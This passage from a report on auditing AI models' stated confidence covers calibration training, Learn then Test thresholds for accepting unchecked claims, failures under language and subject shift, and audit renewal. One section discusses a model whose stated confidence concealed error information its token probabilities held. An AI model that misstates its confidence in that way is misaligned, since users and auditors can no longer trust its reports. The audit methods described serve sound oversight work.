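The ECE makes the improvement look larger than it is. The first model's results are consistent with it reporting 100% confidence almost every time, and replacing this with the base rate would have achieved more than four-fifths of the improvement in the Brier score. The rest came from telling good answers from bad ones, as the AUROC of 0.69 confirms. The reward mattered more than asking the model to think about its uncertainty. When the researchers gave the first model RLCR's instructions to do this, its ECE fell only to 0.34. RLCR's gains carried over only partly to other tasks, where its ECE averaged 0.21 across six sets of questions.

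Later work suggests that a good reward doesn't guarantee informative confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that RLCR lowered the ECE of Qwen3-8B mainly by shifting its answers among a few high confidence values, without teaching it to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Before training, the models in that study stated less than 50% confidence in fewer than 5% of their answers. Reinforcement learning can reward only outputs the model produces, so a model that almost never states low confidence has little chance to learn when to do so. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that, on a set of mathematics problems, a model trained with RLCR stated mostly high confidence and remained overconfident overall.

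This can happen without the model intending to mislead anyone. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, the stated confidence of the model rewarded only for correct answers was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, but the token probabilities of its answers separated them with an AUROC of 0.72. The token probabilities therefore contained information about the model's errors that its stated confidence left out, and training had not rewarded the model for either revealing or hiding that information. An auditor who finds the same mismatch in another system has good reason to call its stated confidence uninformative, but would need other evidence, such as the developer's training records or instructions to the model, to call it strategic.

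## What an audit says about the system's next claims

Users usually want to know how far to trust the claims a system will make next, not just the ones an auditor checked. A conclusion about later claims requires two inferences. The first is from the checked sample to the population it came from, and random sampling justifies it. The second is from that population to later claims. It assumes that the system will produce later claims in the same way, for the same kinds of users and questions, and the sample can't confirm that assumption.

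In the invented audit of 12,000 claims, 204 of the 300 absence claims checked in March were correct. If April's absence claims arise in the same way, about 68% of them should be correct too. The margin of error for a batch of 100 new claims is

1.96 × √(0.68 × 0.32 × (1/300 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.106

or almost 11 points. This is twice the margin for the underlying accuracy, because luck affects the new batch as well as the old sample.

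The 68% describes a group, so the audit supports no such statement about the next single claim.

Even a stated probability of 100% describes a group of answers rather than any single one. Brom tested Jev, a commercial model of the same kind as Laya. Jev's vendor writes that outcomes given a probability of 1 should occur every time. In Portuguese, 724 of the 728 answers given 100% were correct. Jev rounds to the nearest percent, so "100%" can mean 99.5%, and four errors are consistent with good calibration. But all 728 answers had the same stated probability, so it could not show which four were wrong.

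### Setting a threshold for unchecked claims

A common use of an audit is to set a threshold of confidence above which people accept claims without checking them. Suppose a developer promises that at least 95% of the accepted claims will be correct. In an invented audit, the results are:

| Confidence at least | Claims accepted | Correct | Observed accuracy | Chance of a result this good if the true accuracy were 95% |
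|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 100 | 100% | 0.6% |
| 97% | 200 | 197 | 98.5% | 0.9% |
| 95% | 300 | 292 | 97.3% | 3.4% |
| 90% | 400 | 384 | 96.0% | 21% |
| 80% | 500 | 475 | 95.0% | 55% |
| 70% | 600 | 560 | 93.3% | 97% |

Choosing 80% because it is the lowest threshold with an observed accuracy of at least 95% is optimistic. Under this rule, the observed accuracy at the chosen threshold only just meets the target, so the true accuracy is about as likely to be below 95% as above it. Choosing the lowest passing threshold from several also favours thresholds that did well by luck.

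One fix is to require the lower confidence bound, rather than the observed accuracy, to reach 95%. The 80% threshold fails this test because its one-sided 95% lower bound is 93.1%. The last column of the table gives an equivalent test, since the bound reaches 95% exactly when the chance in that column is 5% or less.

Testing many thresholds this way still gives a bad one several chances to pass. The *Learn then Test* procedure, which Angelopoulos and colleagues developed, avoids this by testing them in a fixed order:

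1. List the candidate thresholds before seeing any labels.
2. Start with the highest and test whether its accuracy is convincingly above the target.
3. If it passes, move to the next one down.
4. Stop at the first failure and keep the last threshold that passed.

In the example, 99%, 97% and 95% pass and 90% fails, so the procedure keeps 95%. The developer can then accept 300 claims unchecked instead of 500.

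The guarantee follows from testing the thresholds in order. A threshold is bad if its true accuracy is below the target. The procedure can end on a bad threshold only if the first bad one on the list passes the test, which happens at most 5% of the time. So at least 95% of audits run this way will choose a threshold that meets the target, or choose none.

A sample with too few accepted claims can't pass, even if all of them are correct. Promising 95% accuracy requires at least 59 accepted claims in the sample, and promising 99% requires at least 299, the same number as the zero-error certificate. The procedure skips thresholds that accept fewer claims than required.

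Brom compared these rules in October 2026 on Jev and on several versions of Laya. In each of 190 evaluations, Brom treated a set of labelled decisions as the whole population, drew thousands of samples from it, and set a threshold from each sample. Brom then checked whether the accepted decisions in the full set were as accurate as promised. Brom counted an evaluation as broken if the promise clearly failed in more than 5% of the samples.

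Thresholds chosen by observed accuracy violated the guarantee in 147 of the 190 evaluations, while those chosen by Learn then Test violated it in none. Depending on the model, the average failure rate was between 29% and 48% for the observed-accuracy rule and between 1.0% and 1.7% for Learn then Test.

Learn then Test is safer than the observed-accuracy rule but accepts fewer decisions. Jev could decide 478 of every 1,000 requests alone under Learn then Test, compared with 659 under the observed-accuracy rule. For Laya without extra training, the numbers were 89 and 277. A sample that yielded no threshold also counted as a success, so part of Learn then Test's good record comes from samples where it gave no guarantee. That seems right for a safety rule, but a developer should report how many claims the threshold accepts as well as how accurate they are.

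A looser rule also uses a lower bound but keeps the lowest threshold on the list that passes, even if a higher one failed. In 128 evaluations, it accepted more decisions on average than Learn then Test, but it exceeded the promised failure rate in one of them, at 5.5%. It has no guarantee, so it suits a user who can tolerate occasionally exceeding the promised rate.

These rules work even if the system is miscalibrated, because they use only the order of the confidences. Rescaling the confidences of one version of Laya changed the number of accepted decisions from 882 to 883 per 1,000. The cost-based threshold of 1 − *C*<sub>r</sub>/*C*<sub>e</sub> requires calibrated confidences.

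Claims with higher confidence do have to be right more often, though. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) audited the small on-device language model that Apple offers to app developers. On factual questions, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8%, and its AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than chance. No threshold on that confidence can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Agreement among five repeated answers to the same question worked better, with an AUROC of 0.75 on trivia, so a developer could set a threshold on agreement instead.

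### When the new claims differ from the old

The guarantee covers new claims only if they come from the same source as the audited ones. This condition can fail if the model version, prompt, language, user group or subject changes, or if the claims concern events after training.

The *slack* is the true accuracy of the accepted claims minus the promised accuracy. If the accepted claims are 96.2% correct and the promise is 95%, the slack is 1.2 points. Any change that lowers their accuracy by more than the slack breaks the promise, however carefully the auditor chose the threshold.

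Even small changes in the requests can break the promise. Brom also tested the thresholds on about 3,000 requests in each of two languages, from the same dataset but outside the original 2,000. The rules based on lower bounds, including Learn then Test, still kept the promise in four of six cases but broke it in the other two. In one failure, a version of Laya was 97.5% accurate on the original requests and 96.5% accurate on the new ones. With a promise of 99%, Learn then Test failed in 30% of the samples. In the other failure, overall accuracy hardly changed, but the model's confidence ranked the new requests differently.

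Changing the language did much more damage. Brom set a threshold for Jev on English requests and applied it to translations of the same kind of request in 51 other locales (languages as used in particular countries). The 95% promise held in eight locales and failed in 31% to 100% of the samples in the other 43. The eight were the only locales where accuracy fell by 1.1 points or less, which was within the 1.2 points of slack in English.

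Jev's ECE was never above 3 points in any of these locales, so good calibration wasn't enough to make the English threshold work in other languages. Jev's confidence did fall in the languages where it was less accurate. But the threshold was so low that it accepted over 99% of the English requests, and many of the weaker answers in other languages still cleared it. An auditor who finds a low ECE in Swahili therefore can't assume that an English threshold works there.

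Setting a separate threshold in each language helped. For Laya without extra training, Learn then Test met the target in 35 of the 51 locales, while the observed-accuracy rule met it in three. But in the median locale, Learn then Test accepted only 45 of every 1,000 requests.

A different group of users may simply type less carefully. Brom added ordinary typing errors to the requests, and sometimes also swapped words or removed accents and punctuation. These changes lowered Jev's accuracy by only 0.7 to 2.2 points on average, but a 95% guarantee based on clean text failed in 9 of 12 conditions. An auditor who tidies up users' questions before testing would miss these failures.

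Calibration can change with the subject. Jev's ECE was 2.0 points on the Portuguese requests, 7.6 on sorting news headlines, 16.2 on rating political claims and 17.1 on judging the mood of financial tweets. None of the rules found a threshold that could guarantee even 90% accuracy on the political claims, which was the correct result because only 45% of Jev's 20 most confident ratings there were right.

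Whether an audit's results apply to the system's next claims also depends on the version of the system. Pandey and colleagues note that Apple's published results concern a specialised version that outside developers can't use. They limit their own conclusions to the version available to developers at the time of their tests, and treat any extension to other models or later versions as conjecture.

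### Familiar questions

Developers can train a model to predict its own accuracy, and its audit results may then look better on questions that resemble the training data. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (September 2026), Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how likely they were to get it right. They kept whole topics out of the training data for testing.

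Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost uncorrelated with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on the test topics. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the models stated their confidence in words before training, while a small added component read it from their internal activity afterward.

The researchers then asked whether the trained confidence followed accuracy or something else that usually goes with it. *Accuracy* here is the probability the model puts on the correct option. *Consistency* measures how concentrated its answers are, whether or not they are right:

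consistency = 1 − *H*/ln *M*

where *M* is the number of options and *H* is the entropy of the model's probabilities, a measure of how widely they are spread. Consistency is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it puts everything on one option. Suppose there are four options and a model puts 95% on a wrong one, dividing the rest equally. Its accuracy is 1.7% and its consistency is 0.82. A model that judges itself by consistency will be confident in that answer.

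On arithmetic, the trained confidence of Qwen3.5-9B had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. On the medical questions, the model never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate of random guessing, although it reliably chose a wrong answer on many of them.

Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how close the test questions were to the training questions. The arithmetic test topic fell between topics the model had trained on, while the medical test topics, such as ophthalmology, were new. Confidence followed consistency when models trained on arithmetic were tested on science and medicine. It also did so when models trained on science or medicine were tested on arithmetic, so arithmetic itself isn't the explanation. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence moved closer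 to consistency as the distance from the training questions grew, which also supports their account.

An audit that uses familiar questions can therefore test a model where it has learned how often it is right, and miss its confident errors on other kinds of questions. Public benchmarks are a particular risk because developers and auditors may both use them. Besides sampling real use, the auditor should ask the developer which questions it used to train the model's confidence. The auditor can then measure how far each claim is from its nearest training questions, as Yax and colleagues did, and report near and distant claims separately.

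The study shows correlations, so we can't tell from it how large the calibration gap on unfamiliar questions would be. The models were also small and answered without reasoning first, so larger models that reason may behave differently. The consistency signal was less precise than the signal the models had learned on arithmetic, but it still has some value because it was the one that carried over to new subjects.

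### Keeping an audit current

An audit can go out of date even if the system stays the same, because the facts change. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff hand-scored the answers to 22 of the questions, which covered topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were reliable, but chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. In a few cases, a chatbot's answers to the same question were clearly inconsistent over time, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer.

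Repeating a fixed set of questions is a good way to notice change, because any difference in the answers comes from the system or its sources, not from the choice of questions. It also takes little work because the auditor can reuse the correct answers until the facts change.

Full Fact's 22 questions can't measure calibration. Even if the answers were independent and each had a 90% chance of being correct, the margin of error would be 12.5 percentage points. Asking the questions daily for 70 days would produce 1,540 answers per chatbot, but most would repeat the same successes and mistakes. If the correlation between answers to the same question were 0.5, the 1,540 answers would contain less information than 44 independent ones. Full Fact also scored whether chatbots communicated uncertainty, but that doesn't measure calibration.

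To keep a calibration result current, the auditor needs fresh random samples. Suppose the threshold is set so that 95% of accepted claims should be correct, and each month the auditor checks 100 of them and raises an alarm at ten or more errors. If the true accuracy is 95%, the chance of a false alarm in any month is 2.8%. If accuracy falls to 90%, the chance of an alarm is 55% within one month and 91% within three. Over a year at exactly 95%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 29%, which the auditor could limit with the e-values used for early stopping.

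Wang offers a simple estimate of how long an audit stays valid:

*t* = δ/λ

where δ is the calibration gap the user can tolerate and λ is the rate at which the gap grows. If the tolerance is 5 points and the gap grows by 1 point a month, the audit lasts five months. Wang's examples range from months for medical AI to hours for financial trading. The formula assumes that the gap starts at zero and grows steadily. If the audit already found a gap of 2 points, only three months remain, and a model update can use up the whole tolerance in a day.

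The rate of drift is also hard to measure in time to be useful. An audit of 385 claims has a margin of about 3 points, so the difference between two such audits has a margin of about 4.2 points. If the drift is 1 point a month, the auditor would have to wait more than four months to distinguish it from chance, and by then the five months would be nearly over. The formula is better for choosing a cautious date for the next audit than for deciding that the last audit still applies.

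Some changes should trigger a new audit without waiting for that date. An entry in the audit plan might read:

| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| New model version or instructions, or web search switched on or off | A new audit before anyone relies on the threshold |
| A new language, customer group or subject | A separate sample; people check all such claims until it is complete |
| A law, price or office-holder changes | A fresh check of claims on that topic |
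| Ten or more errors in the monthly 100 | People check every claim until the auditor has set a new threshold |
| A shift in average confidence or in the mix of claims | The next sample moves forward |

The last trigger needs no labels, so the auditor can watch for it every day. It can show that the population has changed, but not whether the system is still calibrated. Wang's argument about label-free estimates also applies here, because a monitor built on old data can't reliably detect miscalibration in new data without some labels from that data.

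The auditor should also re-check the threshold in each period. In one of Brom's experiments, Laya handled streams of 9,000 requests. Partway through each stream, either new topics appeared or some categories swapped meanings. With a fixed threshold, accuracy fell below the promised 95% in 94% to 96% of the periods after the change. Retraining the model on a fixed schedule reduced that share of periods to 83% for new topics and 62% for swapped meanings. Rerunning Learn then Test in every period, without retraining, reduced it to 37% and 21%.

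This required people to label 302 of every 1,000 requests in the first case and 572 in the second. The system had passed most of these to a person. To avoid verification bias, Brom's alarms used only labels from a random 5% of the accepted requests, or about 25 labels per period. One automatic alarm typically took between 1,900 and 2,800 requests to trigger retraining. A larger random sample would have given the alarm more evidence in each period, but it would also have required more checking while nothing was wrong.
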